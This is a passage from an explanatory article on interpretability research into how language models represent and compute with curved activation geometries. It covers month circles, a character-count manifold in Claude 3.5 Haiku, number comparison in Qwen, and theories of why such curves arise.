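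Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle of months directly. They found it at the month's own token throughout the network, but at the final token only from about layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. This late appearance would be weak evidence by itself, and it is much less convincing than the patching between months and sums. They searched only the top five principal components, and Engels and colleagues had missed Mistral's circle of answers in the largest components until they subtracted the other information.

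### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues studied how the model represents numbers during addition by training linear probes for the sines and cosines of the sum in problems like 8 + 5. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a base-ten number system. The same probes also found circles when applied to questions about months, weekdays and hours.

They then picked the 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output vectors overlapped most with the subspace for the answer to a sum. They tested the model with these neurons set to zero, with all the others in the layer set to zero, and with the signs of the 28 neurons reversed. The table gives accuracy in percent for offsets of up to one full cycle.

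| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | Only the 28 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 20.4 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 14.6 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 16.3 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.0 |

A few neurons therefore produce most of this layer's contribution on all four tasks. They fall into groups by period. For example, a neuron whose activity repeats every five numbers adds its output to the plane of the circle with period 5. We can picture each neuron's output as an arrow that is longer when the neuron is more active. The arrows in a group add up to one that points to the sum's place on the circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined arrows for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each pointed to the place for 22 on their own circle.

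Each of Llama's gated neurons multiplies two measurements. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one measurement depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. In one neuron with period 5, the first measurement responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. For example, the neuron picks out 15:00 plus six hours, which is 21:00. On its own, this neuron is the kind of rule that Nikankin and colleagues described. We can see how it contributes to a position on a circle only when we add it to the rest of its group.

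The small size of the groups is also evidence against a lookup table. Two numbers can have 25 different pairs of remainders after division by 5, so a table with one neuron for each pair would need 25 neurons. The group with period 5 has only six neurons, and their arrows still point roughly to the right place as the hour changes.

Some of the evidence is weaker. Feucht and colleagues tried to set the sum to a chosen value by changing only its positions on the circles. On average, the model gave the matching answer, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. The method worked well for "seven months after January" and mostly failed for "three months after January". Probably either other parts of the activation also carry some of the sum, or later layers restore it.

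The claim that the model adds weekdays as ordinary numbers is less secure than the same claim for months and hours. When Feucht and colleagues patched from weekday questions into sums, the answers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But when they set the sum by hand, it worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The model does use the 28 neurons to answer weekday questions, since removing them clearly harms its answers.

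### What is left of the calendar circles

According to these findings, Llama adds using several circles based on ten rather than the twelve-month circle. This is consistent with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation at the month's own token, before the addition. Their plane determines which month the later layers use. If the model then converts August to 8, the months only need to be twelve distinct points, in any order. Their circular order at that stage may come from the training text, as Karkada and colleagues argue. They found that the geometry survives even after removing every sentence in which two months appear together.

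The model could still use the calendar circle after the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 into February, and the circle appears at the final token at about the stage when the conversion would need it. The circle could be part of the conversion, or just the form in which the model stores any month it is about to name. Mistral may also differ from Llama. The evidence that an answer depends on the angle came from Mistral, and Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B.

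The three studies therefore get different distances towards showing that a curve is a computational object:

| Study and shape | Decodable | Changes the answer | Arrangement matters | Operation identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues: circles of days and months | Yes | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark: number helix | Yes | Yes | Likely for addition | Located in GPT-J, not explained |
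| Feucht and colleagues: circles based on ten | Yes | Yes | Good evidence | Mostly, for the addition step |

The entry for the helix is "likely" because GPT-J's errors and the poor accuracy of adding along a line both fit a computation on circles, but a digit-by-digit method would also explain the errors. Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a language model trained on ordinary text computes with circles, though not the circles researchers first noticed. They identify the neurons that receive the month and the offset and show how the neurons' outputs combine into a position on each circle. Their account is less complete than the one for small networks, where researchers compared the neurons' combined output with a formula and measured the error.

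## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters on a curve

Line breaks are far more common in ordinary text than sums with months. Source code, old emails and scanned court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a language model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic first published in October 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It is the strongest evidence so far that a production language model computes with a curve.

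### The line-breaking task

A language model can't see how much room is left on a line. It receives only a list of tokens, with nothing to indicate how many characters each one contains. In one test prompt, the lines have up to 50 characters, and the last one so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with its space, so the model should start a new line first. If the prompt has atomic number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

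The model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line width, and the length of the next word. It has to compute the width from the earlier lines.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones between words, at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

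### A good straight-line fit to a twisting curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (counting from 0) accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). A linear probe would score almost the same on values along a half-circle, so the representation could still be strongly curved.

To see the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found the principal components of the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages trace something like a helix, and in the next three they trace a more complicated twist. (Ten sparse features, each active over its own range of counts, describe almost the same curve.)

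The count is approximate. When the researchers trained probes to pick the exact count out of 150 possibilities, the typical error was about five characters. The probes for high counts also responded to a wider range of counts than the probes for low ones.

### How straight contributions add up to a curve

The model's embedding contains the length of each token. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 turn these lengths into a character count for the line. The heads affected the count about four times as much as the MLPs did, so the analysis omits the MLPs.

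An attention head computes a weighted average, which seems a poor tool for counting. The heads get round this by using the previous line break as a default target. At the start of a line, a head puts all its attention on the break, and later it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention left on the break therefore indicates how far along the line the current token is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes one head in layer 0 in detail:

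- For about the first four tokens, the head attends to the line break. Its output favours counts from 5 to 20 and counts against those from 30 to 80.
- When none of its attention is on the break, the line probably has about eight tokens. The head then favours a count of about 40, which is eight tokens of five characters each.
- If the recent tokens are shorter than four characters, the head shifts its estimate down, towards 10 to 35. If they are long, it shifts the estimate up.
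- When its attention is divided between the break and other tokens, its output is a mixture of these.

Other heads follow the same pattern but shift attention away from the line break at different points. Each layer 0 head's output moves along an almost straight line as the count grows, and the curve appears only when we add the outputs. Suppose one head's output grows until the count reaches 40 and then stays constant, while a second head's output starts growing at 40 in a perpendicular direction. Their sum moves along the first direction, turns a corner at 40, and continues along the second. Several heads with overlapping ranges would round off the corners.

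Five heads in layer 0 are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93. The R² rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers, because the layer 1 heads refine the layer 0 estimate.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores a line's width at the line break that ends it, on a curve much like the one for the count. To estimate how much room is left, it has to compare the count at the current token with a width at an earlier token. This comparison is nearly the same task as finding a token by its count, which an attention head cannot do if both numbers lie on straight lines.

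Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that make this comparison and called them boundary heads. They trained one set of probes for the character count and another for the line width. They multiplied the count probes by a boundary head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix, then measured the cosine similarity between the results. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

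Before the multiplication, each count was most similar to the line width equal to it, but the similarity never exceeded about 0.25. Afterward, each count was most similar to a width slightly larger than itself, with a similarity close to 1. A random head from the same layer produced almost no pattern.

The head's matrices therefore shift the whole count curve along the width curve by a small offset. As a result, the head attends strongly to the line break when the current line is almost full, and the same matrices work for any line width.

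One boundary head cannot measure the remaining space by itself. The first head's output, for example, is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses three heads in the same layer, each with a different offset:

| Head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| First | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| Second | 10 to 20 |
| Third | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output is again almost a straight line, but the three outputs sum to a curve on which the different numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two dimensions hold 92% of the variance. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that other heads must exist to produce the curvature. This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the heads afterwards would be.

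### Deciding whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both curves have straightened considerably. In a simplified plot with the characters remaining on the horizontal axis and the word's length on the vertical axis, the diagonal separates the words that fit from those that do not. In the example, eight characters remain. "Aluminum" needs nine with its space, so it is above the diagonal, and "tin" needs four, so it is below.

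Gurnee and colleagues found a plane that separates the two cases in the average activations. On real text, the plane predicted whether the next token should be a line break with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the errors arose because the analysis used the length of the word that actually came next, when Haiku may have predicted a different one.

This final step is a weighted sum followed by a threshold, so two ordinary linear features would work just as well as a curve. If Haiku computes with a curve, the best evidence is in the boundary heads.

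### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the count's subspace from one early layer and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on its loss for other tokens.

The researchers then changed the model's character count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. They subtracted the average activation for the true count, 42, and added the average for a different count, in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens. The change still altered whether the model predicted a line break when they restricted it to the six-dimensional subspace. A similar substitution in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also altered the prediction.

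These experiments show that the model uses the count in those subspaces. They are much less informative about the curve, because a model with 150 separate detectors, one for each count, would respond the same way.

The counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In files that record changes to computer code, they attend to "@@", which can mark a place where the count should restart. Gurnee and colleagues guessed that "@@" might disrupt the model's predictions in other text, so in another test they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to "@@" as well, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

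They tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but a break usually remained the top prediction. A few, mostly pairs common in code such as ">>" and "||", disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. "@@" also misled the model when it was asked directly which of two texts was shorter.

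This is good evidence that the researchers found the right heads, since they derived the trick from their account of how the heads find the start of a line of text. It does not test whether the model counts along a curve, because a model that counted along a straight line would also miscount if it started from the wrong place.

### Why the curve ripples

Haiku's curve has ripples, although a simple arc would be enough to make the count nonlinear. As two counts get further apart, the similarity between their representations falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and attribute it to packing many counts into a few dimensions.

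Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions but impossible in six. A small example shows what happens. Put the counts around a circle, and give the count at angle θ five coordinates: a constant, the cosine and sine of θ, and the cosine and sine of 2θ. With suitable scaling, every vector has length 1, and the similarity between two counts separated by an angle *d* is

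(1 + 2 cos *d* + 2 cos 2*d*)/5

| Angle between the counts | Similarity with five coordinates | Similarity on a plain circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.31 |
| 108° | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| 144° | 0 | −0.81 |
| 180° | 0.20 | −1 |

The similarity between counts falls faster than on a plain circle. Neighbouring counts are about 1.4 times as far from each other, without longer vectors, so they are easier to distinguish. The drawback is that similarity rises again on the far side of the curve.

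Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern from a simulation in which 100 points moved on the surface of a six-dimensional sphere. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours in the sequence on either side and repelled all the others. The explanation also predicts more ringing when the count is more precise, and in Haiku both precision and ringing increase from layer 0 to layer 3.

A boundary head needs a matrix that slides the curve along itself, and not every rippled curve has one. The curve with five coordinates does. Its matrix moves every count forward by an angle δ by rotating the first cosine and sine by δ and the second pair by 2δ. The curves from the simulation generally have no such matrix. Haiku's curve is fairly close to the kind that has one, since sines and cosines account for at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

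However, a network could have a rippled curve without using it. Karkada and colleagues derived ripples from word statistics alone. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, they assumed that words occur together exponentially less often the farther apart they are in the sequence. They proved that the coordinates of the word embeddings are then sines and cosines of increasing frequency. The low-frequency waves give the curve its overall shape, and the high-frequency ones add the ripples. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and uses those of a sphere to explain how language models represent celestial objects.

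This theory doesn't apply directly to Haiku's count. Years are words with their own co-occurrence statistics, but the text doesn't contain the number of characters since the last line break, so the model has to compute it. Karkada and colleagues list the rippled curves for continuous sequences among the patterns they want to explain. A similar argument might work for quantities that a model computes.

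The ripples in Haiku are probably not just an effect of plotting them with principal component analysis, because they also appear in the similarities between probes and in the way each probe responds to different counts. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", waves that this method can produce from data that merely change smoothly. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that even a long random walk in many dimensions traces regular looping curves when we plot its principal components.

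### What the boundary heads establish

The main evidence that the curve's arrangement matters is the boundary heads' weights. If the counts 60 and 90 traded places on the curve, the heads' matrices would match a count of 60 with line widths slightly above 90, and the model would miscalculate how much room was left on the line.

The heads also perform an identified operation, which compares a position on the count curve with a position on the width curve at several offsets and returns the number of characters remaining. On this evidence, the count curve is a computational object in the full sense.

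The similarities between counts and widths come from probe vectors, and the direction that best detects a count need not be the direction in which the model stores it. The researchers reduced this concern by also measuring the heads' attention on real text, which peaked at different distances from the end of the line, as expected from the weights. But they did not rearrange the counts or move activations off the curve to see whether the comparison failed.

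The work also covers only one task in one model. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it deals with uncertainty about the count, or how it handles words that span several tokens. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other researchers cannot check the boundary heads.

### Looking for the count curve in open models

In February 2026, Sinii and Balagansky of the company T-Tech looked for the same curve in models with public weights. For *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, they wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks, while Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78%. Size was not the main reason for the difference, since Pythia-410M predicted 64% and the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 20%. The researchers suspect that the training data mattered more.

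They then trained linear probes at each layer to predict the character count and found the principal components of the average activations at the layer where the probe worked best.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
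| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In the models with high probe scores, the counts lay in order along smooth curves. These curves were flatter than Haiku's, needing only about three dimensions. The probes worked best in later layers.

The single line width makes these results hard to compare with Haiku's. If every line has room for 150 characters, the count and the characters remaining always add up to 150, so a curve for one is also a curve for the other. The T-Tech researchers found that the curves in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 complete one turn in about 155 characters, close to the length of a line, so the models could be representing position as a fraction of the line.

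It may also explain some of the low probe scores, because a linear probe does badly on a curve that almost closes into a loop. Gemma 3 4B's probe score is only 0.491, yet the Gemma 3 models predicted 64% to 75% of the line breaks. Sinii and Balagansky did not look for boundary heads or intervene on the curves, so they reproduced the finding that a curve exists but did not test whether the models use it.

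In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves for other ordered quantities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They tested bracket depth, code indentation, positions in tables and the sizes of numbers. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component accounted for more than 90% of the variance among the averages. This is closer to a straight line than Haiku's curve, which needed six components to reach 95%, though Bassi and Tomar describe it as a replication. Indentation took up two or three dimensions, and the sizes of numbers formed no orderly curve.

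They also measured how much each attention head's query matrix changed the distances between values. For indentation, some heads in Qwen3 4B changed the distances greatly while roughly keeping the values in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do. This effect was much weaker in the Gemma models. The measure covers only the queries, so it does not show whether the values line up with anything in the keys. Bassi and Tomar found that their interventions lowered probe accuracy, but they did not test whether the interventions changed the models' output.

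The closest match to Haiku's mechanism comes from a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length that ended in a given word. The model almost always got the length exactly right for sentences of up to ten words. Swapping in the activation for a shorter length made the model more likely to end the sentence early, but swaps after layer 18 had almost no effect. The researchers found three heads in that layer that use the target length. The heads are most active at different stages of the sentence, and their combined output grows as the end approaches.

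The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of the same length, the model predicts that a third will have that length too, and it stores the length at the closing mark of each earlier string. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at those marks with ones from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the new length, although the strings in the prompt had 30, 40 or 50 characters.

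The heads' keys, which carry the target length, and their queries, which carry the current position, both lay on curves. For two of the heads, the query for each position was most similar to the key for the equal target length, and the similarities showed the same ringing as in Haiku. The third head matched early positions with longer targets. This comparison used the keys and queries that the model computed while processing text, so the worry about probe vectors in the Haiku study does not apply.

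The evidence that the shape matters is still indirect. The swaps replaced whole activations, so they show where the model stores the length but not whether changing the curve would change the model's behavior. Two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, and the task involves counting down to a target length instead of fitting words into lines. But Llama's weights are public, so other groups can test these heads in ways they cannot test Haiku's.

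## A number curve that a model does not seem to use when comparing

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a curve for numbers, but Hindupur and colleagues found that it seems to work along straight lines when finding the larger of two numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses curves for what seems to be a very similar task, comparing a character count with a line width.

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen prompts that show one worked example and ask for the maximum of two numbers. Qwen answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. The researchers recorded its activations for 1,000 random pairs, each in both orders. In a plot of the first and third principal components at layer 13, the activations follow a curve as the first number increases.

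### Making 12 larger than 61

Suppose one prompt asks whether 99 or 61 is larger, and another asks whether 12 or 61 is larger. Hindupur and colleagues took part of the activation at the last digit of 99 in the first prompt and put it into the second. The model's answer to the second prompt changed from 61 to 12, not 99. The swapped part therefore affects whether the model picks the first or the second number, but the model gets the digits for its answer from somewhere else.

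This swap replaced the activation's position along a single direction, *u*. Hindupur and colleagues found *u* with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust a direction so that swapping along it produces the predicted answer as reliably as possible. They fitted *u* on 128 examples and tested it on 400 others, where the swap worked 94% of the time.

Positions along *u* rise with the number, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a study of models that count objects in images, reports a similar scale for the numbers 1 to 100 in a Qwen2.5-7B model. A logarithmic fit had an R² of 0.95, and a straight-line fit had 0.73. This uneven spacing need not matter for comparison, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm.

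### From two lines to one answer

The comparison takes place at the second number's last digit, in layers 14 and 15:

1. By layer 13, the model has stored the first number along *u* at the first number's token, and the second along a direction *v*₂ at the second number's token.
2. Head 14 of layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is. It copies the first number's size to the second number's token, along a new direction *v*₁.
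3. The residual stream adds the two, giving f₁(y₁)*v*₁ + f₂(y₂)*v*₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and f₁ and f₂ are the scales on which the model stores them. Each pair of numbers is now a point in a plane.
4. Six neurons in the layer 14 MLP respond to limited regions of the plane. One compares the numbers only within a certain range, for example, and another only detects that they are in a certain range.
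5. Six neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these local results. They respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it is not, over the whole range. Their outputs feed a single direction that holds the answer.

The copying in step 2 also keeps the sizes of the two numbers separate. The directions *v*₁ and *v*₂ are almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.08). The direction *u* is much more closely aligned with *v*₂, so copying the first number along *u* would have partly mixed the two sizes.

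A straight boundary in the plane separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. In principle, one neuron could measure which side a pair is on, so it is not obvious why the model makes local comparisons first. Hindupur and colleagues attribute the local comparisons to Qwen's gated neurons, which tend to be active only in part of the plane. The logarithmic scale may also be a reason, because it puts 98 and 99 about nine times closer together than 10 and 11, so a single neuron would need to be very precise at the top of the range.

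The two MLPs have 37,888 neurons in total. When Hindupur and colleagues held just these twelve neurons at their original values, swapping the plane changed the answer much less often.

Qwen can compare numbers without a curve because its attention head only has to find the first number, whereas Haiku's boundary heads have to match two values. Qwen's head can find the number from its position in the prompt, and the MLPs then make the comparison.

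### Three numbers

Hindupur and colleagues then asked Qwen for the largest of three numbers, using 1,500 triples to map the activations and 400 others for the swaps. Qwen seems to keep a running record. At the second number, it stores whether that number is larger than the first. At the third, it adds the sizes of all three numbers, each along its own direction, and stores whether the third is the largest. For 40, 70 and 20, the record would be "yes" at 70 and "no" at 20.

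Before the model answers, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number. Two principal components of the activation there have the same effect on the model's scores as the whole activation.

The evidence for three numbers is weaker. Swaps often failed to change the answer, so Hindupur and colleagues measured how much the swaps changed the scores of the possible answers. They also did not determine how the layer 20 head uses the record to find the right position.

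### Do the tests rule out the rest of the curve?

The table shows how often each swap for two numbers made the model's answer begin with the predicted digit. The prompts differed in the first number in one set of tests and in the second number in the other.

| Token and layer | Part swapped | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, layer 13 | *u* | 94.0% | Not tested |
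| First number, layer 13 | Everything | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Second number, layer 13 | *v*₂ | 0% | 79.0% |
| Second number, layer 13 | Everything | 0% | 98.0% |
| Second number, layer 14 | Plane of *v*₁ and *v*₂ | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Second number, layer 14 | Everything | 82.5% | 98.5% |

The layer 14 results are good evidence that the comparison doesn't need the rest of the curve. Swapping the plane leaves everything outside it unchanged, so in the example with 99 and 12, any other coordinates of the number curve would still indicate 12 while the plane indicated 99. If the later layers relied on those coordinates, leaving them unchanged should have weakened the effect of the swap, but swapping the plane worked almost as well as swapping everything.

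The plane also seems to carry the sizes of the numbers without their digits. When the whole layer 14 activation from a prompt about 55 and 70 was swapped into a prompt about 55 and 33, the model output 30, a mixture of 33 and 70. Because of such mixtures, swapping the whole activation produced the complete predicted number only 11.5% of the time when the second number differed, compared with 94.0% for swapping the plane.

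In another test, Hindupur and colleagues set the two positions in the plane by hand, trying a grid of nine values for each number. The model's preference for the first number changed as expected, along contours roughly parallel to the boundary. The order of the numbers along each line therefore affects the answer, which makes the straight lines computational objects in the comparison by the same standard that applies to curves.

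The layer 13 results are harder to interpret because swapping *u* worked in 94% of tests, while swapping the whole activation, which includes *u*, worked in only 7.2%. Both swaps give the activation the same position along *u*. If later layers depended only on that position, the two swaps should work equally well, apart from a small difference due to the rescaling step.

So later layers must respond to information outside *u*. That information must be about the first number, because the two prompts are otherwise identical up to that token. It could be the rest of the curve or the number's separate digits, and it might affect the answer without being part of the comparison.

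Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. In six small language models, swapping DAS directions had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to DAS's training objective, which rewards directions with large effects.

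In an extreme case, swapping activations along a learned direction can change a network's output even though the network never uses the information in question. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Changing the input moves the first from 0 to 1, but later layers respond only to the second, which is always 0. Swapping the whole activation therefore has no effect on the output. Swapping only along the diagonal moves the activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which changes the second coordinate and so the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found directions like this in the MLP layers of real language models and described the swap as activating a dormant pathway.

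Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that DAS may have found a shortcut. Makelov and colleagues think this problem is less likely in the residual stream, where *u* lies. A second training run also found almost the same *u*, but this is weak evidence against a shortcut, because the direction with the largest effect can be unique even when it is a shortcut. A shortcut is less of a concern for the plane, because its effect did not exceed that of the whole activation, and *v*₂ is the top principal component, which was not trained to change the answer.

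The swaps also tested only easy comparisons. Hindupur and colleagues chose numbers at least 10 apart, so that the first digit of the answer would show which number the model had picked. About a fifth of all pairs of two-digit numbers are closer than that. The rest of the curve might help the model tell 98 from 99, where the logarithmic scale is least precise. Some layer 14 neurons respond specifically when the two numbers are close, but no swap tested those cases.

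Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them. A language model may have a backup mechanism that becomes active only when the usual one fails, and that mechanism could use the curve. They also limit their claim to ordered quantities that do not wrap around. A single direction could not compare weekdays in the same way, since Sunday comes both after Saturday and before Monday.

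*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also found a mismatch between how clearly a shape appears and how much models use it. It studied the boundaries where numbers gain a digit, such as between 9 and 10. Numbers on either side of a boundary were most clearly separated in layers 16 to 27, but patching along the separation in those layers changed the models' confidence in telling numbers apart by only 0.01 to 0.06. Patching at layers 5 and 8, where the separation was still forming, changed it by up to 0.62.

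### How word counts produce a circle

If models don't always use their curves, we need another explanation for why they have them. The proof by Karkada and colleagues that word statistics can produce the circle of months starts from three facts or assumptions about word embeddings:

1. Each pair of words has a score, which is roughly the logarithm of how often the two words occur near each other divided by how often they would do so by chance.
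2. Training gives each word a vector, and the dot product of two vectors approximates the pair's score.
3. For two months, the score depends only on how far apart they are in the year. December and January have the same score as June and July.

As a simple example, suppose each of the four seasons scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it, and −1 with the opposite season. Each vector must then have length 1. Summer's vector must point the opposite way from winter's, and the vectors for spring and autumn must be perpendicular to both. The only possible arrangement is a square, with the seasons in calendar order around a circle.

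For twelve months, let C(*d*) be the score of two months that are *d* apart. Any such list of scores can be written as a sum of waves:

C(d) = c₀ + c₁ cos(30°d) + c₂ cos(60°d) + … + c₆ cos(180°d)

The sum needs no sines because going *d* months forward or back gives the same score.As in the attention example, the dot product of two points on a circle depends on the cosine of the angle between them. If month number *i* has the coordinates √c₁ cos(30°*i*) and √c₁ sin(30°*i*), these two coordinates therefore reproduce the first wave of every score. Two more coordinates with 60 degrees in place of 30 reproduce the second wave, and so on. The constant c₀ adds the same coordinate to every month, which disappears when we subtract the average. Since the dot products fix the vectors up to a rotation or reflection, the embeddings must have this shape. (This version assumes that none of the c values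 is negative. Karkada and colleagues also prove a version without that assumption.)

In Wikipedia, the scores fall off roughly exponentially as the months get further apart, so the slowest wave is the largest, with up to four times the variance of the next. This is why a plot of the first two principal components shows a circle. The second wave bends the circle into a saddle, which is visible only in three dimensions.

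The derivation does not refer to any calculation with months. It also explains why the circle survives when Karkada and colleagues delete the information about which months occur together. Many other words are seasonal, so "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" more with August. With the months' own scores removed, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the months' order around the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

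The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the many Wikipedia articles about the wars. It is hard to think of a date calculation that would need those kinks.

Karkada and colleagues tested their theory on months, years and US states. Qwen's number curve is probably more complicated, because the model receives numbers one digit at a time, so most numbers are not single words with their own counts. The curve's roughly logarithmic scale also suggests that any regularity in the text would have to depend on the ratio of two numbers instead of their difference.

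Karkada and colleagues also used this theory to prove that a weighted sum of the waves can recover a word's position, such as the year, and that adding more waves makes the sum more accurate. Word statistics can therefore produce both a curve and a direction that works as a linear probe, so the case that Qwen uses straight lines depends on the swaps.

### Similar concepts, nearby points

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) reached a related conclusion in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* without assuming anything about word counts. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as years, where the distance is the time between two years. They assume that each value has its own point on the curve, with no jumps between neighbouring values, and that the cosine similarity of two nearby points depends on the distance between their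 values.

Suppose the vectors have length 1, and the similarity of the vectors for two values that differ by a small amount *d* is about 1 − *kd*², for some constant *k*. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their similarity, or about 2*kd*², so the vectors are about √(2*k*) × *d* apart. The length of the curve between any two values is the sum of many such small steps, so it is proportional to the difference between the values.

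Modell and colleagues tested this prediction on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Lengths along the curve matched the prediction much better (a correlation of 0.99) when they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

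The theorem would hold even if no later layer used the curve. It also determines only lengths along the curve, and curves that bend differently can have the same length.

### Inherited curves can still be useful

Karkada and colleagues argue that representations matter because a model uses their geometry in its calculations, and they cite line breaking and addition as examples. Their theory explains how a network could come to have a curve, and training could then adjust later weights to use it.

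Modell and colleagues suggest that a curve might be useful because a neuron could use it to pick out middle values in one step. If a network stores a quantity *z* between 0 and 1 on a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily as *z* grows. If it stores *z* on a curve, as both *z* and *z*², a weighted sum can also give *z* − *z*², which is largest when *z* is 0.5. Qwen's layer 14 neurons also respond to particular ranges of numbers, but the gated neurons seem to produce those responses themselves from positions along straight lines.

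The same model could also use a curve for one operation but not another. Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to comparison and say that addition may depend on more intricate shapes, as the number helices in other models suggest.

Knowing how a curve arose therefore doesn't tell us whether a model uses it. If the statistics of text would produce a circle of months anyway, we should expect to find one whether or not later layers depend on it, so finding one is little evidence that they do. A shape is stronger evidence when the statistics could not have produced it. For example, the small networks that add modulo 113 were trained on a random sample of pairs, so neighbouring numbers occurred together no more often than distant ones, and the circles in the networks' embeddings must have come from learning to add.

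## Moving activations along a curve instead of a straight line

Steering can test whether a network depends on the path between two activations it normally produces, which patching can't do because it replaces one with the other in a single step. In steering, a researcher changes an activation by a chosen amount during a run, usually by adding a fixed vector, and observes the output. If the network depends on a curve, moving the activation gradually along that curve should give sensible outputs at every step. Moving it in a straight line between the same endpoints should give worse outputs, because the line leaves the curve.

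On the ideal weekday circle, the curved path from Monday to Thursday goes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight path cuts across the circle, and its midpoint, (0.05, 0.22), is much closer to the centre than any day.

### Steering Llama's answers

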